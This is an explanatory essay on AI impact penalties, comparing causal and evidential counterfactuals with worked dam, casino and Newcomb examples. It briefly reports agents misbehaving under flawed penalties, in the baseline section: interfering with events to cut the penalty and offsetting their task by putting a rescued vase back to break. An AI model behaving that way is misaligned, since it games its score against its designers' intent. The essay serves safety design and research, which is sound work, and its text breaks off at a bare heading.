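# Causal or evidential counterfactuals in impact penalties

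## What is an impact penalty, and what is the dispute over counterfactuals?

An impact penalty is a term that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's score, so that the agent loses points for changing the world more than its task requires. Computing the penalty requires predicting how the world will go given the action under consideration, and how it will go given some alternative, usually doing nothing. The penalty increases with the difference between the two predictions.

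AI safety researchers have proposed many such penalties since the mid-2010s. They have argued mostly about which alternative to compare with and how to measure the difference, and much less about the word "given". The world given an action can mean either the world that the action would bring about or the world one should expect on learning that the agent took it. Philosophers have debated this distinction for half a century, under the names causal and evidential decision theory. The same action can receive different penalties under the two readings.

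### Why penalise impact

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering spam from an account, or curing someone's cancer. A weak system would pursue these goals more or less as intended. A very powerful one could meet them by turning the Earth's resources over to paperclip production, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient along with the tumour. A list of prohibitions would have to grow with the system's power, from "don't kill anyone" to "don't imprison anyone" to something about happiness and liberty, and so on. Armstrong and Levinstein propose penalising large changes of any kind instead of listing the harms.

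The bet behind this is that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler thing to specify than "have no bad side effects". Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference page *low impact* puts the case in terms of values: which changes count as bad depends on human values in all their untidy detail, whereas the bare amount of change might not. A list of forbidden effects also fails as soon as the agent gains the power to affect something that nobody thought to list. If the task is to paint all cars pink, a low-impact agent should avoid doing it with self-replicating machines that carry on replicating once the cars are pink, even if no one ever mentioned such machines. (It is only a bet. Most of the page goes to ways in which simple definitions of impact break.)

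Impact penalties also have a more everyday motive. Designers often get the score wrong at first, notice the resulting misbehaviour and correct it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that the correction comes too late if a robotic factory assistant has already smashed expensive equipment. An agent that disturbs little in the meantime leaves its designers room to fix their mistakes. Companies that deploy AI agents today have much the same aim, though OpenAI pursues it through a written instruction rather than a term in a formula. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells its assistants to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. For example, an assistant clearing out old promotional email should offer to archive the messages, which the user can reverse, before deleting anything.

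Armstrong and Levinstein write the formula as

U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary utility function that scores the task, such as the number of spam messages caught. R is the penalty, which grows with the agent's impact and has no upper bound. The factor μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. In this proposal, u should have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much trouble, because with an unbounded u the agent could always make up for a larger penalty with more task success.

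The weight μ also has to separate intended effects from unintended ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate this with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room can walk around the vase and lose only a second or two, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. It cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty for the eggs. This requires a well-chosen μ, which is hard to find. A designer could start with a huge value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow, so the agent might still do nothing after a million reductions and become dangerous at the next one.

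### Three baselines

R still needs a definition, which Krakovna and colleagues split into two choices, a baseline (the alternative world with which to compare the agent's world) and a measure of deviation from it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses an example from earlier work to show why the choice of baseline matters. A robot has to go shopping and must open the front door to get out. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall.

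The simplest baseline is the starting state, the house as it stood when the robot began. The door was shut and the vase was whole, so a broken vase counts against the robot, as it should. But so does every other change in the house, including the movement of clock hands. The robot would also lose points if someone ate the last of the bread, so it has an incentive to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they produced it in a small simulated sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the food, but a penalty based on the starting state led it to knock a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it.

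Under the inaction baseline, the penalty depends on how much the house differs from how it would be by now if the robot had never acted. The clock would have moved and the bread would be gone anyway, so neither adds to the penalty. Closing the front door brings the house closer to the baseline, which gives the robot a reason to close it. But the penalty can also give the robot a reason to undo its task. The groceries would not be in the cupboard if the robot had never gone out, so once it has its reward for fetching them, it could lower the penalty by carrying them back to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. In their test case, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

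Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. It compares the house with how it would be if the robot did nothing at this step, given all its earlier actions. Doing nothing therefore incurs no penalty, and each action is penalized once, when the robot takes it. Since the vase falls only some time after the door opens, the penalty needs a forecast. The agent's model predicts what happens if the robot opens the door and then stays idle, and what happens if it leaves the door shut and stays idle. The vase breaks only in the first case, so the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards earns the robot no credit, because by then the open door is part of the baseline. Lindner and colleagues conclude that none of the existing baselines allows good offsetting while blocking bad offsetting.

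Two measures of deviation dominate the literature. Relative reachability measures how much harder it is for the agent to reach a state than it would have been from the baseline, averaged over all possible states of the world. Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action increases or decreases the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

Both remain in use as starting points. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts during operation. The general method has not changed much either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises this literature as fixing a baseline, often a world in which the agent takes no action, and penalising departures from it. The choice of deviation measure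 matters less than one might expect for the question about "given", so let Y stand for whatever feature of the world the penalty tracks, such as the number of broken vases, and let ∅ stand for the no-op, the designated action of doing nothing.

### Conditioning and intervening

Probability theory has a standard way to express "given". The conditional probability of S given A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

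The probability of S given A is the share of cases with A in which S also holds. It captures what A is evidence for, whether or not A influences S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more likely because it is evidence that the coin favours heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

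Expressing influence requires an additional tool, usually the do-operator from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. The operator is applied to a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a graph with three variables: a hidden state s that the agent cannot see, the agent's action a, and an outcome e that the agent then observes.

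s → a  s → e  a → e

The hidden state affects both what the agent does and what happens, and the action affects what happens. The joint probability then breaks into one factor per variable:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The notation do(a) means that something outside the graph sets the action to a. The action then no longer depends on s, so one deletes the factor P(a | s) and leaves the other factors unchanged. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same operation as surgery on the graph, in which one finds the node for the agent's action, cuts the links from its causes, fixes its value and lets the change spread forwards.

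For the outcome e, the two readings of "given a" come out as

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning on the action updates beliefs about the hidden state, while intervening leaves them unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a way to procrastinate and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. Looking at cat pictures raises the probability of bad air under P(· | a) but doesn't change it under P(· | do(a)).

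The do-operator requires a causal graph, and two people with different graphs can get different answers from the same statistics. Conditioning on an action a needs no graph, but it requires P(a) to be greater than zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is a problem for a deterministic agent whose behaviour is fully predictable, because every action except the one it will take has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on any of those other actions are undefined.

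### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Each reading of "given" yields a theory of rational choice. Let u(e) be the utility of outcome e. In evidential decision theory the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e)

and in causal decision theory the action that maximises

Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e)

In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the first quantity as an action's news value and the second as its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals. The most effective action is usually also the one with the highest news value. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

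An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
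|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Either way, taking both pays $1,000 more. To state this with the do-operator, let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Intervening on the choice doesn't change q, so taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

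The argument for taking one box is based on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Given that the agent takes one box, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher conditional expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

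Defenders of one-boxing add that people who reason their way end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the set-up happens to reward irrationality, and that even a one-boxer with a million dollars would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can accept that it would be rational to make oneself a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that the rational act is to take both once the boxes are full or empty. Critics of evidential decision theory, following the philosopher David Lewis, accuse it of "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an act for what it would be a sign of. Professional philosophers remain split. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

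Newcomb's problem also has everyday counterparts. Everitt and colleagues reduce it to the condition that P(s | a) differs from P(s) for some state s that the action does not affect. Employers forecasting whether a candidate is trustworthy, or parents forecasting what their children are up to, create the same structure with ordinary powers of prediction. An AI system may face predictors with access to its source code.

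### Which "given" belongs in the penalty

This dispute applies to impact penalties because computing R requires a "world given a" and a "world given ∅". The evidential reading compares Y under P(· | a) with Y under P(· | ∅), while the causal reading uses P(· | do(a)) and P(· | do(∅)) instead.

The shopping robot shows how the causal and evidential readings can diverge. Suppose the robot tends to stay in on windy days and always shuts the door properly when it goes out. Suppose also that on windy days a draught from an old window sometimes topples the vase, whether or not the robot is home, and that the model which computes R has no record of the wind. On the evidential reading, the robot doing nothing is evidence that the day was probably windy, so the baseline world contains more broken vases than an average day. Going shopping is evidence of calm weather, and so of fewer broken vases. A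 penalty on any change in the number of broken vases would then apply to a difference the robot did not cause. On the causal reading, wind is equally likely in both worlds, so the expected number of broken vases is the same and the trip adds no penalty for them.

The dispute over impact penalties is about what the designer should write into the agent's score, while the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how an agent should choose. A designer could give an evidential penalty to an agent that otherwise chooses its actions by causal reasoning, or a causal penalty to one that otherwise reasons evidentially. A view on Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't settle which penalty is the better safeguard.

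The literature on side effects mostly does not address the choice between causal and evidential counterfactuals. Krakovna and colleagues call the inaction baseline a counterfactual state, and Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that defining a baseline involves counterfactual or causal reasoning, both of which people have written about for centuries. Lindner and colleagues, in a section on using "probabilities instead of counterfactuals", propose replacing a single predicted course of events with a distribution that averages over chance disturbances such as the weather. This leaves the choice open, because one can compute such a distribution by conditioning on the agent's actions or by intervening on them. A recent exception is *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents that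 make payments or send emails. Its definition is explicitly causal. An action has side effects if the distribution of designated external records under do(a) differs from the distribution under the no-op, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change.

Armstrong and Levinstein address the question in a footnote. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never comes on, and they call an AI low-impact if the world conditional on its being on is not too dissimilar from the world conditional on its being off. They concede that one might prefer "subjunctive or counterfactual suppositions" if what matters is the expected causal consequences of switching the AI on rather than its evidential impact. They use ordinary conditional probability "for the sake of simplicity" and give no other reason. The simplification is fairly safe in their set-up, because random noise on a wire determines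 whether the AI comes on, and such noise is not evidence of much. It is less safe for an agent's own actions, because the agent usually takes them for reasons, and those reasons may be correlated with Y.

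## How do the causal and evidential penalties differ in formula and in value?

A designer who wants to penalise an agent for its effect on Y can use the causal difference, the evidential difference, or a hybrid that statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. The hybrid is the action's effect on Y, averaged over only the occasions when the agent chooses the action. It helps explain the other two because it separates the part of the evidential difference that the agent causes from the part that its choice only indicates.

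### Three formulas and an identity

Write Y_a for the value Y would take on a given occasion if something set the action to a, and Y_∅ for the value it would take under the no-op. Only one of these values ever comes about, and the other is a counterfactual. The three differences are

Causal: E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(∅)]

Evidential: E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = ∅]

Effect on the treated: E[Y_a − Y_∅ | A = a]

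E[Y | do(a)] is the average of Y_a over all occasions, so the causal difference is the average of Y_a − Y_∅ over all occasions. The effect on the treated averages the same difference over only the occasions where the agent takes a. If a drug helps only the sick, and most people who take it are sick, its average effect on those who take it is much larger than its average effect on the population.

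The designer also has to decide how the penalty treats the sign of the difference. Suppose Y measures something bad, such as damage. An absolute penalty uses the size of the difference, so the agent loses points for any change in Y. A one-sided penalty deducts points only if the difference is positive, meaning that things get worse. A signed penalty also gives the agent credit for improvements.

One more rule links the formulas. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states it under its usual name, consistency: if an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, everything else stays as it was. So on the occasions when the agent does take a, Y equals Y_a, and when it takes the no-op, Y equals Y_∅. Substituting these into the evidential difference, then subtracting and adding E[Y_∅ | A = a], gives

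E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = ∅]

= E[Y_a | A = a] − E[Y_∅ | A = ∅]

= (E[Y_a | A = a] − E[Y_∅ | A = a]) + (E[Y_∅ | A = a] − E[Y_∅ | A = ∅])

or in words,

evidential difference = effect on the treated + selection term

The selection term measures how Y would have differed between the occasions when the agent acts and those when it does nothing, if the agent had done nothing on all of them. It therefore includes no effect of the action. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding (2023) derives the same identity for medical and economic data and calls this term selection bias, because a statistician who wants the effect of a treatment has to remove it. Without randomisation, it can be arbitrarily large.

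Krakovna and colleagues argue for the inaction baseline on the grounds that events the agent did not cause add nothing to the penalty. This argument assumes that the selection term is zero, and it holds if one computes both worlds causally. On the evidential reading, the world where the agent does nothing is one where it had no reason to act, and events it did not cause may be rarer there.

### A worked example

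Take an invented case. A controller at a dam can open the spillway, which releases water from the reservoir, or leave it shut, which is the no-op. One day in ten brings a storm. The controller opens the spillway with probability 0.9 on a stormy day and 0.1 on any other day. Y is the damage in the valley, in arbitrary units:

| | Spillway shut | Spillway open |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 100 | 40 |
| No storm | 0 | 5 |

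The model that computes R contains all of these figures but has no record of the day's weather.

The evidential difference depends on how often storms occur on days when the spillway is open and on days when it is shut. The controller opens it on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of days. Half of those days are stormy, so the average damage on them is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5. Only about 1.2% of the days with a shut spillway are stormy, and damage on those days averages 1.2. The evidential difference is therefore 22.5 − 1.2 = +21.3.

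For the causal difference, the chance of a storm stays at 0.1 whatever the controller does. Expected damage is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 with the spillway open and 0.1 × 100 = 10 with it shut, so the difference is −1.5.

On days when the controller opens the spillway, doing so is equally likely to reduce damage by 60 or increase it by 5, so the effect on the treated is −27.5. If the controller had left the spillway shut on those days, damage would have averaged 50, compared with 1.2 on the days when it did leave it shut, so the selection term is +48.8. The two terms add up to +21.3, as they should.

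The evidential figure is a good forecast. Someone downstream who hears only that the spillway is open should expect damage of 22.5, not 8.5. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that causal decision theorists agree that the ordinary conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of how things will go once the agent has acted, and object only to using it to choose the act. However, +21.3 has the wrong sign as a measure of the controller's effect on the valley.

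Now suppose the controller earns a task reward of 10 for opening the spillway and 0 for leaving it shut, and the penalty weight μ is 1. Leaving it shut scores 0, so the controller opens it if opening scores more than 0.

| Version of R | Difference | Score for opening, absolute penalty | Score for opening, one-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | +21.3 | −11.3 (stays shut) | −11.3 (stays shut) |
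| Causal | −1.5 | 8.5 (opens) | 10 (opens) |
| Effect on the treated | −27.5 | −17.5 (stays shut) | 10 (opens) |

Whether the penalty is absolute or one-sided, the causal version lets the controller open the spillway, and the evidential version keeps it shut because it counts the improvement from opening as a worsening. With an absolute penalty, the effect on the treated also keeps the spillway shut, but for the opposite reason: opening prevents so much damage that it counts as a large change to the world. This is a familiar fault of absolute penalties, and a one-sided penalty fixes it for the effect on the treated.

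### How the terms cancel or add

In the dam example, the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel. They would have the same sign if opening the spillway increased storm damage. Suppose storm damage is 120 with the spillway open, because the water hits a village, and the other numbers stay the same. The effect on the treated becomes +12.5 and the selection term is still +48.8, so the evidential difference is +61.3. The causal difference is only +6.5. Opening is now harmful on both readings, but the evidential difference is more than nine times as large as the causal one.

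The effect on those who act and the selection term can also cancel completely. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl) describes a casino with two slot machines that adjust their odds to the customer. Which machine a customer prefers depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking, and the casino has set each machine to pay badly to customers inclined to play it. Customers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. Inspectors who assign random customers to a random machine measure 30% on both. The evidential and causal differences between the machines are therefore both zero. Yet *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calculates that a customer who is about to play one machine would win 45% of the time by switching to the other. For people drawn to a given machine,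 the effect of playing it instead of the other is 15% − 45% = −30 percentage points, which a selection term of +30 points cancels in the evidential difference.

(A designer who found the causal and evidential penalties to be equal might conclude that nothing links the agent's choices to Y except its effects. The casino is a counterexample.)

The casino example also suggests a way to measure the effect on the treated. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose interrupting an agent just before it acts, recording what it was about to do, and then assigning the action at random. Comparing outcomes between occasions with the same intention gives the effect for that intention. With only two actions, a simpler method works, because the overall average of Y_∅ is a weighted average over the days when the agent acts and the days when it doesn't. At the dam, a trial that forced the spillway shut would find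 average damage of 10. The 82% of days on which the controller leaves it shut anyway contribute 0.82 × 1.22 = 1 of that. The remaining 9 must come from the 18% of days on which it would have opened the spillway, so average damage on those days is 9 / 0.18 = 50, the counterfactual damage used above.

The evidential difference and the effect on the treated both depend on the agent's habits, while the causal difference does not. Here are four controllers at the same dam:

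| Controller's habit | Evidential | Causal | Effect on the treated | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each day | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Opens on 90% of stormy days and 10% of others | +21.3 | −1.5 | −27.5 | +48.8 |
| Opens on every stormy day and no others | +40 | −1.5 | −60 | +100 |
| Opens on 10% of stormy days and 90% of others | −44.6 | −1.5 | +4.2 | −48.8 |

The controller with perfect judgement has the largest positive evidential difference of the four, because its open spillway is a sure sign of a storm. The backwards controller has a large negative difference, because it mostly opens the spillway when there is no need. A one-sided evidential penalty would be zero for this controller, even though it does more harm than good on the days when it opens the spillway. This is a bad pattern for a safety measure, because the penalty falls on agents that step in when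 things are going wrong but not on those that interfere when things are going well.

The evidential penalty is also unstable because it depends on the controller's habits. If the penalty leads the controller to leave the spillway shut, the 0.9 and 0.1 no longer describe its behaviour, and if it never opens the spillway, E[Y | A = a] is undefined. Sjölander notices a similar "touch of circularity" in evidential decision theory itself, where the act depends on an expectation that takes the distribution of acts as given. The answer there is that the agent's model exists before the act and helps to cause it. A designer can likewise fix the frequencies in advance, but they may then no longer match the controller's behaviour.

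### What averaging leaves out

The causal penalty is only 1.5 because opening the spillway does a lot of good on one day in ten and a little harm on the other nine, and these effects nearly cancel when averaged before taking the absolute value. If the designer instead takes the absolute value of each day's effect before averaging, the causal penalty is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. That is more than the task reward of 10, so the controller then leaves the spillway shut.

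Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this kind of cancelling by comparing whole distributions. They sort possible worlds into cells according to the values of a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their candidates for R is the largest gap, over all the cells, between a cell's probability if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off. If damage is the only variable in the dam example, the causal R is 0.9 out of a possible 1, because zero damage has probability 0.9 if an intervention shuts the spillway and 0 if one opens it. The evidential R is 0.99. These two values hardly differ, although the causal and evidential changes in average damage had opposite signs. A measure like this has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a controller that prevents floods from one that causes them.

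*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) keeps the sign of an action's effect but applies it case by case. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have the same average effect, since 80% of patients survive under either, but the second kills some people who would have lived without it (10% of all patients). The paper defines harm in each case as how much better off the person would have been under some default action, or zero if they would have been worse off, and then averages over cases. It subtracts this average harm, times a weight, from the agent's utility. In effect this is a one-sided impact penalty with the default action as its baseline.

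On the days when the dam controller opens the spillway, the expected harm in this sense is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the expected benefit is 0.5 × 60 = 30. Benefit minus harm is 27.5, the effect on the treated with its sign reversed. A penalty on harm alone would take 2.5 points from the controller, whereas the one-sided penalty on the average took nothing, and the controller would still open the spillway. Harm is hard to measure, however, because it depends on the pair of values Y_a and Y_∅ in each case, and no experiment can observe both. It is easy to calculate at the dam because the weather determines both values, but in medicine, and for most agents, it requires a full causal model. Richens and colleagues also assume that no unobserved factor influences both action and outcome, which is false at the dam if the model has no weather record.

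### When the versions agree

All three differences at the dam use the same four damage figures and differ only in how they weight stormy and dry days. The causal difference weights the effect in each kind of weather (−60 and +5) by how common that weather is overall, 0.1 and 0.9. The effect on the treated weights the same effects by how common each kind of weather is on days when the spillway is open, 0.5 and 0.5. The evidential difference uses the open-day weights for the damage with the spillway open and the shut-day weights for the damage with it shut. If there is only one kind of weather to average over, all three differences are equal.

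Let X be everything the penalty's model conditions on, all of it fixed before the agent acts. Suppose that among occasions with the same X, the agent's choice is independent of Y_a and of Y_∅, and the agent has a nonzero chance of taking each action. Then the three differences are equal when each is computed given X = x.

The proof is one line:

E[Y | A = a, X = x] = E[Y_a | A = a, X = x] = E[Y_a | X = x] = E[Y | do(a), X = x]

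The first step uses consistency, and the second uses the assumed independence. The third holds because X comes before the action, so setting the action leaves X unchanged. The same equation holds with ∅ in place of a, and subtracting it from this one shows that the evidential difference equals the causal one. The effect on the treated also equals both differences, because independence makes E[Y_∅ | A = a, X = x] equal to E[Y_∅ | A = ∅, X = x], so the selection term is zero.

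The independence holds in two main cases. The first is when X includes every factor that drives both the action and the outcome, as it does if the penalty's model has a storm reading. On a stormy day, damage is then 40 with the spillway open and 100 with it shut, whether one conditions or intervenes, and all three differences are −60. On a dry day, all three are +5. The second case is when something randomises the action, as the coin-tossing controller does, and X can then be empty.

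The same result holds in decision theory. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) condition both causal and evidential expected utility on what the agent has observed. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the agent's choice gives no further evidence about their contents, so an evidential agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. Sjölander points out that it makes little sense to distinguish the two for a single, fully described agent. Once X includes every relevant fact about the agent and its situation, only one value of Y is possible for each action.

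The penalty can still be a bad one when the two formulas agree. With the storm reading and an absolute penalty, opening the spillway scores 10 − 60 = −50 in a storm and 10 − 5 = 5 on a dry day. Under either interpretation of "given", the controller now leaves the spillway shut in every storm and opens it in good weather. The storm reading made the formulas agree but made the controller's behaviour worse, because the absolute penalty can now apply in full on the days when opening does the most good. With a one-sided penalty, the controller opens the spillway in all weather.

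The conditions are also hard to meet. As Ding stresses, no test on the data can confirm that X contains every common cause, so the designer has to argue for it from knowledge of how the agent works. Putting everything the agent observed into X would cover the common causes, since any outside factor has to reach the agent's decision through its inputs, but it can violate the other requirement, that both actions have some chance given X. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.1 at the dam arise because the controller reads a gauge that is right nine times in ten, and opens the spillway exactly when the gauge indicates a storm. If X is the gauge reading, then given a storm reading the controller never leaves the spillway shut, and the evidential baseline E[Y | A = ∅, X = storm reading] is undefined.

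A little randomness fixes this. If the controller ignores the gauge on one day in a thousand and tosses a coin instead, both actions occur for each reading, and all three differences given a storm reading are −27.5. The effect on the treated had the same value when the model had no weather record. For an agent that acts on a single signal, the effect on the treated is the causal difference conditional on that signal.

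Fully randomising the action, as in a trial, also makes the causal and evidential versions agree, but for a different reason and only while the trial lasts. The casino inspectors' randomised trial correctly measured a 30% win rate, but customers who chose for themselves still won only 15% of the time. Likewise, a designer who tests an agent by assigning its actions at random will find no selection term and will learn nothing about how well the agent chooses when to act.

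All of this assumes that "open the spillway" is one action. If it covers both opening one gate slightly and opening all of them, do(open) has no definite meaning until someone specifies which, whereas conditioning on an open spillway averages over whatever mixture the controller tends to use. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in economics, where a variable such as "years of schooling" combines very different experiences. It shows that even with random assignment, the estimated effect of such a variable can be negative although every component has a positive effect. A penalty on coarsely described actions could go wrong in the same way under any of the three formulas.

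### The penalty's formula and the agent's decision theory

So far the formula for R has decided everything, and it has not mattered whether the controller is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. That is because the designer computed R in advance, as a fixed function r(o, a) of what the model observes and what the agent does. An agent that knows o and is considering a can look up the penalty, and

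E[r(o, A) | A = a] = r(o, a) = E[r(o, A) | do(a)]

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer because, once a is settled, there is nothing left to be uncertain about. (The two kinds of agent may still disagree about the task reward, if that depends on something the action is evidence for. At the dam it is simply 10 for opening.)

The designer could instead wait and penalise the actual damage. The agent then has to forecast Y, and its forecast depends on its decision theory. Suppose the penalty is the observed damage minus a baseline that is the same whatever the controller does, so the baseline drops out of the comparison. Suppose also that the controller, like the penalty's model, has no weather reading and knows only its own habits. If it maximises causally, it expects 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 from opening the spillway and −10 from leaving it shut. If it maximises evidentially, it expects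 10 − 22.5 = −12.5 from opening it and −1.2 from leaving it shut.

| How the controller loses points | Causal maximiser | Evidential maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Causal penalty, computed in advance (absolute) | Opens | Opens |
| Evidential penalty, computed in advance (absolute) | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| Damage, charged afterwards | Opens | Stays shut |

Oesterheld proves a general result of this kind for an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, which can be a person or a reward function. The overseer estimates how good the outcome is, either as E[U | a, o] or as E[U | do(a), o], and the agent likewise chooses its action by either conditioning or intervening. If the overseer scores the agent on its action alone, the agent behaves according to the overseer's decision theory in all four combinations. If the overseer observes so much of the world that knowing the action adds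 no information about U, the agent behaves according to its own decision theory. Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants to leave the choice of decision theory to the overseer should have it assign the score before it observes the outcome. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

An impact penalty only partly fits the case where the overseer sees the outcome, because it compares that outcome with a baseline world that nobody will observe. Suppose the controller opens the spillway, a storm hits, and the damage is 40. That is 38.8 worse than the average damage on days when the controller leaves the spillway shut (1.2), 30 worse than the average if something had forced the spillway shut every day (10), and 60 better than what this storm would have done with the spillway shut. Applying the penalty after the outcome is seen leaves the forecast of Y to the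 agent's decision theory, but the designer still has to choose the baseline.

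## What if the action only reveals a bad state of the world?

An impact penalty compares two worlds, so a designer could save work by forecasting the state of the world once and using that forecast for both. Decision theorists have long known that this shortcut can lead to terrible decisions. In an example by the philosopher James Joyce, a driver parks in a rough part of town and a stranger offers to "protect" the car for $10. Drivers who refuse always come back to a smashed windshield, which costs $400 to replace, while drivers who pay find their cars undamaged.

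| | Windshield smashed | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns. One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and the dominance principle tells the agent to choose it. Here that means refusing and losing $400. The principle fails because the state depends on the act: the stranger smashes the windshields of people who refuse. (The case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is also a dominance argument, but there the choice does not affect the state.)

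The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard one in economics, required the states in a decision problem to be independent of the acts. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, worried that people often can't find such states. In his example, a nation reasons that it should disarm because disarming is better whether there is war or peace, but overlooks that its weapons may be preventing war. Jeffrey's solution was to weight each state by its probability given the act. By this rule, the driver expects to lose $10 by paying and $400 by refusing.

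David Lewis proposed a causal remedy, which keeps one set of probabilities for all acts but restricts what can count as a state. His states are "dependency hypotheses", which *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) defines as maximally specific propositions about how outcomes do and do not depend causally on the agent's acts. "He will smash the windshield if and only if I refuse" can be part of a dependency hypothesis, but "the windshield gets smashed" is not one. Whether or not they pay, the driver is almost sure that he will smash it if and only if they refuse, and if that is true, paying is much cheaper than refusing.

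The same mistake can occur in an impact penalty. Take an invented case in which a maintenance agent can flush a heating system. Flushing raises the chance of a burst pipe from 0.01 to 0.5, and a burst does damage of 100. Suppose the penalty's model forecasts a burst with some fixed probability q, and compares the damage with and without the flush in each state:

R = q × (100 − 100) + (1 − q) × (0 − 0) = 0

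A burst pipe does the same damage whether or not the agent flushed the system, so the penalty is zero for every q. A simulator that replays a recorded day with the agent's action changed would make this mistake if the recording included the burst. The causal and evidential penalties both avoid it. Each uses an expected damage of 50 with the flush and 1 without it, which gives a penalty of 49. Lewis's remedy also gives 49, using one fixed forecast over three states. If flushing never prevents a burst, the pipe has a 0.01 chance of bursting either way, a 0.49 chance of bursting only if the agent flushes the system, and a 0.5 chance of holding either way.

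The evidential version has an advantage here. Khan notes that evidential decision theory gives the same answer however one divides up the states, while many causal theories need the right division. If a designer's causal graph has no arrow from the flush to the pipe, the causal penalty is 0, but the evidential penalty, estimated from records of what happened after past flushes, would still be 49.

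### The smoking lesion

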